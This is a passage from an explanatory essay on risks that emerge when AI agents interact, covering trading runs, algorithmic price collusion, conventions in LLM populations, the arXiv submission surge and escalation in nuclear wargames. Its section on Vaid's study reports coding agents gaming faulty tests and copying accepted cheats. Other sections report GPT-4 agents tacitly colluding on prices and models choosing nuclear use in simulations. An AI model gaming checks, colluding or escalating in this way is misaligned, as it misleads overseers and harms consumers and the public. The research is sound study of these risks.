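The programs were much simpler than today's AI agents. Waddell & Reed's program followed a fixed rule and did not learn. The crash is good evidence that interacting trading programs can cause a collapse, but weak evidence about how often agents that learn and reason would cause one.

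### Risk that traders create for themselves

Economists call risk *endogenous* when it comes from how market participants respond to events and to one another, rather than from the events alone. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) argue that AI will mostly amplify old causes of such risk: financial firms borrow heavily, rush for safe assets when their survival is in doubt, and cannot see who else is in trouble.

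On perhaps 999 days out of 1,000, a firm tries to make as much money as it can within its limits, and on the remaining day it tries to avoid bankruptcy. Danielsson and Uthemann reduce the decision on that day to either running, which means selling risky assets and calling in loans, or staying, which means holding on or even buying.

The best choice depends on what others do. Suppose two funds each hold an asset that will be worth 100 if neither panics.

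| | Other fund stays | Other fund runs |
|---|---|---|
| This fund stays | 100 | 60 |
| This fund runs | 90 | 75 |

If a fund expects the other to stay, it should stay too, because it would get 100 by staying and 90 by running. If it expects the other to run, it should also run, because it would get 75 by running and 60 by staying. Running becomes the better choice once the chance that the other will run exceeds 40%. The same two funds with the same assets can therefore end up with 100 each or 75 each, depending only on what they expect of each other. Economists call this *strategic complementarity*, meaning that one party's action makes the same action more attractive to others.

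An AI agent that correctly judges a shock to be minor can profit by buying what others are selling, which supports the price. But if it concludes that a crisis is coming, it sells at once, because the first to sell gets the best price. A run that used to take days or weeks could take minutes or hours. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect AI to lower volatility on most days but worsen losses on the few bad ones.

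They also expect AI's judgement to be worst in a crisis, when it matters most. A typical rich country has a systemic banking crisis about one year in 43, each crisis differs from the last, and firms do not reveal in advance how they will react. Training data is therefore of little help in predicting the next one. The programs of 2010 followed fixed rules, but AI agents can learn from competitors and may try to influence one another.

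The argument is plausible, but Danielsson and Uthemann offer little direct evidence about AI, and they acknowledge that no notable AI-driven crisis had occurred when they wrote. They also treat AI as a rational maximiser, but the language models in the Federal Reserve experiment ignored other traders' behaviour unless a prompt explained why it mattered, so they would have been slow to join a run. An investment firm would probably correct this in its own agents.

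### A formula for feedback between AI traders

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, try to put the amplification into a formula. Its central quantity, the systemic risk coupling, has four ingredients:

Coupling = φ × ρ × β ÷ λ′

- φ (phi) is the share of institutions that trade using AI.
- ρ (rho) is how much the AI systems' errors have in common. At 0 their errors are independent, and at 1 they all receive the same signal.
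- β (beta) is how strongly a wrong price changes the true value of what is being traded. If a company is worth 100, its shares trade at 90 and β is 0.28, its value falls by 2.8 in the next period, for example because lenders see the low price and charge it more.
- λ′ (lambda prime) is price impact, or how far a given amount of buying or selling moves the price.

As in Kohli's simulation, losses grow by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − coupling). With ρ at 0.60, β at 0.28 and λ′ at 0.5, a market where 35% of institutions use AI has a coupling of 0.12 and losses 13% larger than without AI. Doubling that share to 70% doubles the coupling to 0.24 and more than doubles the extra loss, to 31%.

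Several results follow mathematically from the assumptions. If β is zero, similar AI traders make prices more volatile but do not set off the amplifying loop, and if ρ is zero, the coupling is also zero. Pressure on fund managers to copy their peers can make AI adoption jump instead of rising gradually. The jump is hard to reverse if people lose the skill to judge investments without AI.

Meng and Chen estimated these numbers using quarterly reports from 10,957 American investment managers for 2013 to 2024. They put φ at about 0.70 based on how similar portfolios had become, not on a count of AI users. They put ρ at about 0.60 because returns varied 36% less between pairs of AI-using institutions than between other pairs. They based their β of 0.28 on how long gaps between prices and estimated values last, but acknowledge that slow learning by investors could produce the same pattern. They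 conclude that AI makes extreme losses 18–54% larger.

The evidence for that range is weaker than it looks. The three estimates multiply to about 0.12, so the result also depends on λ′, which Meng and Chen do not list among the quantities they can estimate. The rise in portfolio similarity was also small, from 0.089 before late 2016 to 0.100 afterwards, on a scale where 1 means identical. The growth of index funds and of a few giant companies could have contributed to the rise. Meng and Chen control for both but accept that they cannot rule out every other explanation.

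One of their tests supports the idea of shared errors. In turbulent quarters, AI users' returns were about as similar to one another as in calm quarters, while other institutions' returns became less similar. One would expect this if AI users make the same mistakes in all conditions. But the data cover few crises, and quarterly reports cannot show what happens within a day. Meng and Chen's figures for trading during individual crashes come from the model, not from market records.

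The formula's treatment of price impact is also puzzling. Meng and Chen derive that price impact, λ′, falls as AI spreads, and describe this as a loss of market depth, the ability to absorb orders. But when price impact is lower, orders move prices less, which means the market is deeper. Dividing by λ′ also makes feedback strongest where trades move prices least, whereas in Kohli's fragility index a higher price impact increases the danger. The claim that risk accelerates as adoption grows depends partly on this treatment of price impact, but the more basic claim that similar traders are more dangerous when falling prices do real damage does not depend on it.

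### Collusion without agreement

Interacting AI systems can also keep prices steady but too high. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing on high prices, but learning programs may arrive at them without any agreement.

Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a day at high prices and 6 when they compete. A seller that undercuts its rival earns 15 for one day. If the rival responds with a two-day price war, the seller gains 5 and then loses 4 twice, so it loses 3 overall. The sellers don't have to discuss this, because each can learn from experience that a price cut leads to a worse week.

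In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues showed that simple programs can learn to keep prices above the competitive level. They had Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market, choosing from 15 possible prices in each round. The programs had access only to the previous round's prices and their own profits. On a scale where 0% is the profit under full competition and 100% is the profit of a monopoly, pairs of programs reached roughly 70–90%. Markets with four sellers still reached 56%.

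High prices alone could mean that the programs had failed to learn to compete, so Calvano's team forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other responded by cutting its price too, and over the next several rounds both returned to the high price. Economists call the result collusion because of this pattern of punishment and forgiveness.

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, which could buy AI-based pricing software from about 2017. The economist Stephanie Assad and colleagues could not see which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how often and how quickly stations changed prices. In the first version of their study, from 2020, profit margins rose by about 9% on average at adopting stations with competitors nearby, but did not rise at those without. Where two stations shared a local market, margins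 rose by 28% if both adopted and did not change if only one did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted, which fits the idea that the programs needed time to learn, though the researchers never saw the software's rules.

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji have applied the idea to financial markets. In their simulations, several learning programs have information about an asset's true value and trade alongside uninformed investors and a market maker that sets the price. If the programs trade aggressively, the price soon reflects that information and their profits disappear. The programs learned to trade less aggressively, which earned them more than competing would have but made prices less accurate.

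The researchers found two ways this can happen. When there is little random trading, the programs can infer from the price that a rival has traded too much, and punish it by trading aggressively themselves. When there is a lot of random trading, they cannot detect this, but profits can still stay high because of a flaw in how they learn. Suppose aggressive trading is profitable on average, but a program loses money on its first few attempts. Its estimate of the strategy's profitability falls, so it stops trading aggressively and never corrects the estimate. A program that is lucky at first keeps trading aggressively and gradually corrects its estimate, so the errors that last are the ones that favour caution. If all the programs learn this way, they all become cautious without needing to understand anything about their rivals.

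### Whether the laboratory result carries over

The usual objection to these experiments is that learning takes too long, since a real market would change many times before the programs finished. Calvano's programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds. Half a million rounds would take almost 1,400 years at one price change a day, and just under a year at one a minute.

A company could train its program in a simulation first, but collusion learned there may not carry over to the market. Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn reported in 2022 that programs that had learned to collude with one partner stopped when they met another. They had learned the habits of a particular rival, not a general strategy. Prices also depend on how the programs learn. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices were much closer to competitive levels when programs also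 worked out what they would have earned at prices they had not tried.

Language models weaken the objection about training time because they already have general knowledge of business and strategy. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer placed pairs of GPT-4 agents in a market much like Calvano's for 300 rounds. Each agent received recent prices, sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

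The agents settled on prices well above the competitive level. Small changes in the prompt's wording affected these prices, which were higher when the prompt included a warning against undermining profitability than when it included a note that a lower price usually brings more sales. In their written reasoning, the agents often mentioned a wish to avoid price wars. A company that wrote the first prompt might not realise it was encouraging anything unlawful, and a regulator who read it would find no instruction to collude.

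This experiment addresses the objection about time better than the objection about artificial settings. The two agents used the same model, sold similar products, and faced no new competitors. Agents from different companies might find it harder to settle on a common price, but Kim and colleagues found that capable models make similar errors, which suggests that the difference may be modest. The German study covers a real market but not language models. There is strong evidence that learning agents can sustain high prices without agreeing to, and fairly good evidence that pricing software has raised some real prices. The evidence doesn't yet show how common this is among the language-model agents now in use.

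### Agents that never settle

Learning agents do not always settle on a stable price, high or low. Two sellers may undercut each other in small steps until almost no profit is left. One of them then raises its price sharply, and the undercutting begins again. Economists call this an Edgeworth cycle.

Cycles can also arise because agents overreact as a group. Suppose trading agents choose every hour between two exchanges that work equally well when each handles half the orders. One hour, exchange A gets 60% of the orders, which is 10 percentage points too many. If the agents' combined response moves *s* times the excess to the other exchange, each gap is 1 − *s* times the last one. With *s* at 0.5, the gaps are 10, 5 and 2.5, and the imbalance shrinks toward zero. At 1.5, they are 10, −5 and 2.5, so the agents overshoot but the imbalance still shrinks. At 2, the gap alternates between 10 and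 −10 forever, and above 2 it grows until something limits it.

An agent that corrects a fifth of an imbalance each time it acts may look cautious, and a test of that agent alone would show a slow, steady return to balance. But if ten such agents act at the same time without allowing for one another, their combined correction is twice the size of the imbalance.

When the exchanges are not equally good, a strong enough collective response can produce chaos instead of a regular cycle, even though the agents' learning rule contains no randomness. Thiparat Chotibut and colleagues proved this for a standard rule in which agents gradually favour whichever option has worked better. They also proved that the long-run average stays exactly at the balanced split, so a regulator who checked only monthly averages would see a balanced market and miss the chaos.

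## How AI use changes the behaviour of groups and institutions

Agents that react to one another can also settle into stable behaviour, sometimes a habit that none of them chose for the group. A convention is a habit of this kind, arbitrary but useful because others follow it, like shaking hands or driving on the right. Institutions also rely on conventions, many of them unwritten, such as how good a paper should be before its author submits it to a leading conference.

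### How a convention takes over

A convention can spread even if nobody tries to spread it. Suppose people meet in pairs and do better if they make the same choice. Someone whose choice matched repeats it next time, and someone whose choice didn't match tends to copy the other person's. Each match makes a choice slightly more common, so the next pair is more likely to encounter it. This feedback amplifies small early leads until one choice takes over.

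*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) found that language models behave in much the same way. It used a naming game, which researchers had previously run with people. Most populations consisted of 24 copies of one model. At each step, software paired two agents at random, and each picked a name from the same ten letters, listed in random order. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent's prompt included its last five games but did not mention a wider group, so it had no incentive to seek agreement beyond its current partner.

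Even so, every agent in populations of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was using the same letter by about the fifteenth round. The older Llama 2 took longer to agree. Populations of 200 agreed in a similar number of rounds.

Some letters won much more often than others, even when individual agents had no preference at the start. In one test with only two letters, Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no history chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, statistically no different from a coin toss. Yet populations of these agents favoured M because of how agents responded after playing both letters. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q chose M next 84.8% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M chose Q only 45.1% of the time. By the third game, the share choosing M had risen to 56.3%, and the lead grew in later games.

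This bias is emergent by the wider definition, because a test of one agent's first choice would miss it. A tester could still find the asymmetry by giving a single agent invented histories, if they thought to look for it.

### When a minority tips the rest

A small group that never changes its behaviour can overturn a convention. Suppose everyone in a large population uses an old name, except for a committed minority that always uses a new one. After every five random meetings, each ordinary agent adopts the new name if enough of its partners used it, and otherwise uses the old one. The more easily ordinary agents switch, the smaller the minority needs to be.

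| Partners out of five needed to convert an agent | Smallest minority that converts everyone |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 3% |
| 3 | About 17% |
| 4 | About 40% |

The outcome changes abruptly with the minority's initial size. If agents adopt the name used by most of their last five partners, a minority of 15% persuades a few others and then stops gaining, with about 20% of the population using the new name, while a minority of 20% eventually converts everyone.

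Ashery and colleagues tested how many committed agents it took to overturn the choice of a population that had already agreed on one of two letters. For Llama 3, 2% was enough to overturn the weaker letter, or one agent in a population of 48. For Llama 2, overturning the stronger letter took 67%. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned their weaker letter without any committed agents. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%, so a platform that assumed agents resist pressure as well as people do could badly overestimate or underestimate their resistance.

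The game differs greatly from real use. Agents met at random, each population ran on a single model, and the letters had no meaning. The prompt also asked each model to predict a player's next move, and the researchers treated that prediction as the move itself.

### Cheating that spreads

Agents can pick up harmful habits from one another as well as arbitrary ones. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking in coding agents, where an agent passes an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed. An agent could cheat, for example, by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that test's input. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and required agents to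 report a task they could not complete.

Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round, and software labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

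A third of team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was empty and they had nothing to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Of 68 single agents who received that sentence, 30 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated when the sentence was left out. The sentence therefore led to the first cheating, while later cheating came mostly from copying other agents' work.

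A single accepted cheat had a large effect on three OpenAI models, and further examples added less.

| Model | Cheating with no accepted cheat in the record | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a cheat had been accepted. These results may not hold for other tasks or versions of the model. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

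An agent that sees an accepted cheat gets both a method that works and a sign that the group tolerates it. To separate the two effects, Vaid kept the code the same and changed only the label. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. Approval therefore increases copying, but rejecting a cheat is not enough to prevent more cheating if other agents can still read it.

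The habit of cheating persisted most within a single conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of the remaining agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12% when the honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

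The network results are weaker evidence of copying than the label experiments, because some agents cheated before any neighbour had. In a follow-up experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail was enough to raise cheating from 0% to 14%. On a second problem, none of 3,055 submissions involved cheating, so how far a cheat spreads depends heavily on the task. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments and tested only programming problems with one faulty test.

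Even so, the same model with the same rules behaved very differently alone than in a group. Vaid, and Ashery and colleagues, showed this by direct comparison, without a test for synergy. Vaid explains the cheating by comparing the models to people, who break rules more readily after seeing others do so. In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) asks whether researchers can assume that machines will simply mimic humans, and whether theories of human crime will explain how agents behave with each other. The experiments suggest that such theories can predict the direction of an effect but not its size, which varies widely between models.

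### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit, gave researchers a much larger population to study outside the laboratory. AI agents began posting, commenting and voting there in public in early 2026. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports more than two million registered agents, and *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analyses 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents.

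Some of the activity looked like an emerging culture. Early posts spread a religion called "Crustafarianism", concerned with memory and identity. Thousands of similar posts could have at least three explanations. People may have told their agents what to write, agents running on the same few models may have produced similar text independently, or agents may have read and copied each other's posts. Only the last explanation involves interaction between agents.

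Researchers disagree about how much people contributed to activity on Moltbook. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* says Moltbook has no human users in the loop. But *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz that calls Moltbook a network "Any Human Can Control", and *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a news story suggesting that human trolls were behind claims of an AI takeover. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) concludes that nobody can tell from public posts alone how much of this activity came from human prompting and how much from the agents' own choices.

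The evidence for interaction is mixed. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, and converged on and enforced the norms of particular communities. But they showed little emotional reciprocity and held few real dialogues. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) concludes that Moltbook either thinly imitated human social media or hosted social behaviour very unlike that of humans.

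*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* found that AI agents show many of the statistical regularities of human online communities. These regularities are weak evidence that the agents form a society, because a forum's design can produce some of them. For example, if the front page lists popular posts first, those posts will collect more votes whether the readers are people or AI agents.

Moltbook's owner could settle part of the question by hiding a spreading post from a random half of agents and checking whether they still wrote similar ones. Only the owner could run this experiment, and *Form Without Function* cites a March 2026 Reuters report that Meta had acquired the platform. Until someone runs such a test, Moltbook shows that agents can fill a forum with recognisable social patterns, but the controlled experiments provide much better evidence that agents acquire habits from one another.

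### When every author writes more

AI can change a human institution even if no AI agents interact, because people who use AI may do far more of something than the institution can handle. The figures for science are unusually clear. Researchers post papers on arXiv, the largest server for work that has not yet been peer reviewed, and volunteers screen the submissions. The September figures below come from *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), and the October figure comes from *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026).

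| Month | Submissions to arXiv |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026, the first month of a new cap | 42,152 |

Submissions to arXiv doubled in eight years and then almost doubled again in two. If they had kept growing at the earlier rate, about 10% a year, arXiv would have received roughly 24,700 in September 2026. It received nearly 16,000 more than that, which the earlier growth rate does not explain.

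Boboris, writing for arXiv, names AI tools as one cause of the surge in submissions and reports a sharp rise in submissions per author across open repositories. This rise is consistent with AI making each author more productive, but submission counts do not show how authors wrote their papers. According to 闻乐 (2026), submissions to arXiv's category for AI research grew more than sixfold over two years while other categories roughly doubled, so part of the surge probably reflects interest in AI as a subject.

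Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a relatively small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. On 1 October arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month, including rejected ones. Avasthi (2026) objects that how much science enters the record now depends on volunteers' time instead of on how much research is being done.

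The October record does not prove that the cap failed, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. The blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, required authors to send their papers to arXiv by its deadline of 2 November. arXiv received 1,789 more papers in October than in September. STOC listed 1,665 papers, though many of those would have gone to arXiv anyway and some probably arrived before or after October.

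STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years, according to its *Explaining the New Policies*, which predicts 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new limits. In early November the list stood at 1,665, about double the earlier totals, despite a limit of five papers per author. The final number may be lower because STOC's *Author Video Instructions* required authors to upload a video explaining each paper by 16 November or have the paper counted as withdrawn. According to STOC, submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year. ICLR now allows 20 papers per author, but only one from authors who have never published at a major AI conference.

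*A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (Feige, 2026) says it is becoming more common for AI tools to produce, almost entirely, papers that match the quality of those at major conferences. STOC's organisers worry that authors can now solve important open problems without understanding them well enough to answer questions.

Authors who write more papers can overload a field with reviewing. Suppose 1,000 researchers each write two papers a year, and each paper needs three reviews. Each researcher must then do six reviews a year. If AI doubles everyone's output, each must do twelve. An author gets all the credit for writing an extra paper, but the whole field shares the work of reviewing it.

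So far these effects only add up, but they become emergent if reviewers and authors start to react to each other. Suppose an overworked committee begins to accept 15% of weak papers instead of 5%. An author with ten weak papers can then expect 1.5 acceptances instead of 0.5, and has more reason to submit them, which adds to the committee's work. The arXiv and STOC figures can't show whether this loop exists, because they measure the number of papers, not why authors submitted them.

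STOC's organisers also fear that authors will no longer screen their own work. Theorists have typically not submitted papers that fall short of the conference's standard, which spared reviewers from having to reject them. Newcomers who can produce a plausible paper with AI may not know about this convention, and established authors may abandon it if they see that others have.

### Individual gains and a narrower range of topics

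Even if journals and conferences could review every submission, AI might change what scientists study. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, and the latest version covers 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who did not.

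More productive scientists may adopt AI sooner. Hao and colleagues addressed this by comparing scientists with similar early careers, and those who used AI still had an advantage. This makes a real effect of AI more likely, but scientists with similar early careers can still differ in ambition, funding or access to data.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used a language model to turn each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then drew batches of papers and measured how widely the points in each batch were spread. The spread was 4.63% smaller for AI-assisted papers than for the others, and this narrowing appeared in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. The researchers also report that scientists engaged with one another 22% less.

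In the study's measurements, AI-assisted papers cluster more tightly than other papers. The narrowing of science as a whole is an inference. AI-assisted papers made up only 0.75% of the total, and adding a tight cluster to a large field shrinks the field only if scientists leave other topics to join the cluster. The proposed cause is also an inference, based on the finding that AI use was concentrated where data were plentiful. A topic's popularity and funding explained almost nothing.

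Most of the evidence comes from older kinds of machine learning, and the study leaves out computer science and mathematics, so it cannot explain what happened at STOC. Its results for language models are preliminary.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports more positive findings, linking AI use to greater novelty and more citations, although the benefits depend on how scientists use AI. The two studies can both be right, because a thousand papers could each combine ideas in a new way while all relying on the same protein database.

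### Whether these are ordinary effects of a new tool

A sceptic could argue that these effects are not specific to AI. Statistical software and online databases also helped researchers to publish more and drew them towards problems that suited the tools. Papers that share any one technique probably cluster more than papers in general. Hao and colleagues compared AI-assisted papers with all other papers, so the 4.63% difference they found might be typical of a popular method. A comparison with papers that used another technique, such as gene sequencing, would be a better test.

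The objection is strong for the narrowing of topics but weaker for the overload. Submissions to arXiv were growing by about 10% a year before language models became popular, and growth then rose to about 40% a year. Earlier tools also left authors with most of the work of producing a paper. Boboris notes that there used to be a practical limit on how quickly anyone could produce papers, and moderators could restrain the few people who far exceeded it. AI has removed much of that limit, but the number of willing reviewers has not risen to match.

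The objection does not apply to the experiments on agents, because AI systems that read one another's work are members of the group as well as tools. Their behaviour can spread, as when an agent starts cheating because another copy of it got away with cheating. A statistics package's behaviour cannot spread this way.

Reviewers can use AI too, and STOC allows it. This may restore some balance, but the correlated errors that Kim and colleagues found suggest that a reviewer's model may miss the same mistakes as the author's. STOC expects authors and reviewers to disclose how they used AI, so its records could eventually show how often that happens.

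## Rival military systems and the danger of fast escalation

Hostile armed forces keep their AI systems secret from each other, because a rival that knew how the systems respond could exploit them. The systems therefore never run together in a test, and may first interact in a crisis. No regulator has authority over both sides to investigate such an interaction, whereas after the flash crash investigators could at least combine the exchanges' records and interview the trading firms.

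It is also difficult for a state to test its own systems. Assaad and Williams (2026), in *Technology and tactics*, argue that a realistic test may be impossible until someone has acted on a system's output and seen the consequences. A state cannot check its rival's systems either. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), there is no way to verify whether an advanced model's decisions would lead to catastrophic escalation.

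### Richardson's arms race

A simple model shows why it matters that neither side can examine the other. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. In his arms-race model, each side's military effort rises in response to the other's and falls because of its own cost:

Yearly change in side 1's effort = *a* × (side 2's effort) − *m* × (side 1's effort) + *g*

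Yearly change in side 2's effort = *b* × (side 1's effort) − *n* × (side 2's effort) + *h*

The rates *a* and *b* measure how strongly each side reacts, *m* and *n* measure how strongly cost holds it back, and *g* and *h* stand for grievances. If side 1 permanently adds one unit of effort, side 2 eventually settles *b*/*n* units higher. Side 1 then responds with *a*/*m* times that increase, or *ab*/*mn* units. The increases shrink from round to round if *mn* is greater than *ab*, and grow if *mn* is smaller. The prices of the Amazon book followed the same kind of rule.

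Suppose both sides start with no arms, and *m*, *n*, *g* and *h* are all 1. The table shows each side's effort for two values of the reaction rates.

| Years | *a* = *b* = 0.8 | *a* = *b* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 31.9 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 268 |

When both reaction rates are 0.8, their product *ab* is 0.64 and both sides level off at 5, but when both rates are 1.2, *ab* is 1.44 and the race never ends. The two cases still look much alike after one year.

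Each side knows at most its own rates. A government with *a* = 0.8 and *m* = 1 may consider itself restrained. If its rival has *n* = 1, the pair is stable when the rival's *b* is 1.2 (*ab* = 0.96) but unstable when it is 1.3 (*ab* = 1.04). The government could try to estimate *b* from the rival's past behaviour, but the estimate would be out of date as soon as the rival changed its software.

Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that every pair among three countries can be stable while the three together are not. For example, suppose each country reacts to each of the others at a rate of 0.6 and has a cost rate of 1. Any two of them are stable because 0.6 × 0.6 is 0.36, which is less than 1. But with all three present, each country reacts to its two rivals at a combined rate of 1.2, which exceeds its cost rate.

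An arms race can start without hostile intentions. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* show that an unstable pair can race even if both sides are content, meaning that their grievance terms, *g* and *h*, are negative. With reaction rates of 1.2 and both grievances at −1, the two sides are in balance at 5 units each. They keep arming if both move slightly above 5 and disarm if both move slightly below it. Richardson thought that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions "is really only defensiveness".

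Richardson tested the model on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary before the First World War. Their total rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. He estimated that goodwill between the two alliances would have offset about £195 million a year. The excess over that figure grew from about £4 million in 1909 to £10 million, £20 million, £44 million and then £94 million in 1913, roughly doubling every year as an unstable race would.

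The fit is impressive, but it is based on only five years of budgets. Smith notes that spending can also grow exponentially for domestic reasons, such as pressure from the arms industry, and that later studies found limited evidence of stable reaction rates. Richardson called the model a description of what people would do "if they did not stop to think". The model is therefore useful for showing how stability can depend on both sides at once, but not for forecasting.

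### How AI could raise the reaction rates

Crises already leave leaders little time to think, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns that AI may leave them even less time to respond and make failures harder to deal with.

AI may speed up reactions more than restraint, which could make Richardson's pair unstable. Software can propose a counter-move in seconds, but diplomats still need hours to find out what the other side intended. If AI instead made all four rates ten times higher, *mn* and *ab* would both be a hundred times larger and the pair would be as stable as before, though a race that was already unstable would escalate ten times faster.

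AI can also affect what commanders see through decision-support systems, which collect and analyse data to inform a person's decisions. Assaad and Williams describe a hypothetical one that monitors sensors for missile launches and searches intelligence reports for anything unusual. It combines the results into a threat analysis for the decision-maker and for other models that suggest military options. If the threat analysis is wrong, the suggested options will be wrong in the same way, and their agreement may look like confirmation. Some of the models may also have learned from peacetime data, which could make them least reliable in a crisis.

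Assaad and Williams knew of no state that used such systems to decide whether to go to war, except indirectly through intelligence work. They worry less about a leader obeying a machine than about subtle influences that are hard to trace. They also cite a 2020 wargame in which AI-enabled systems were poor at interpreting people's attempts to signal deterrence, which made escalation more likely.

War would start fastest if both sides automated their responses. People call this a "flash war", by analogy with a flash crash. Suppose two rival air-defence programs each keep their forces one alert level above the other side's, on a scale from 1 to 10. Both are at level 1 when a faulty radar reading moves one of them to level 2. The other goes to 3, the first goes to 4, and one side reaches level 10 on the ninth move. If an officer takes twenty minutes to approve each move, this takes three hours,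 during which someone might telephone the other side. If each move takes two seconds, it takes 18 seconds. Testing either program against a rival that stayed at a fixed level would not reveal this escalation.

No war is known to have started this way. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping also agreed to keep AI out of launch decisions, according to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025). These commitments cover the final decision, but AI could still influence the warnings, alerts and conventional attacks that lead up to it.

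### Language models in simulated crises

Because nobody can test rival military systems together, researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. In an early experiment, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make military and foreign-policy decisions while another model described the consequences. All five escalated at first, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. Jensen and colleagues add that the escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

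*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totalling 329 turns, as leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither player could see the other's choice until both had committed.

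At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% escalated to threats of a strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Threats rarely worked, since opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its earlier restraint led opponents to underestimate how far it would escalate. In one game, Gemini predicted a purely conventional attack on the final turn, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign. Payne acknowledges that games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

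The outcome of a scenario about defending an ally depended heavily on the players. Payne scored actions from 125 for nuclear signalling to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, with tactical nuclear use starting at 450.

| Players | Highest action in the game | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | 850 | 16 |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | 575 | 19 |
| Two copies of GPT-5.2 | 125 | 40 |

This resembles Richardson's point that stability is a property of the pair, but it is weak evidence of emergence because each pairing played only one game, and an aggressive model may escalate against any opponent. A better test would have each model face the same fixed sequence of moves as well as a live opponent.

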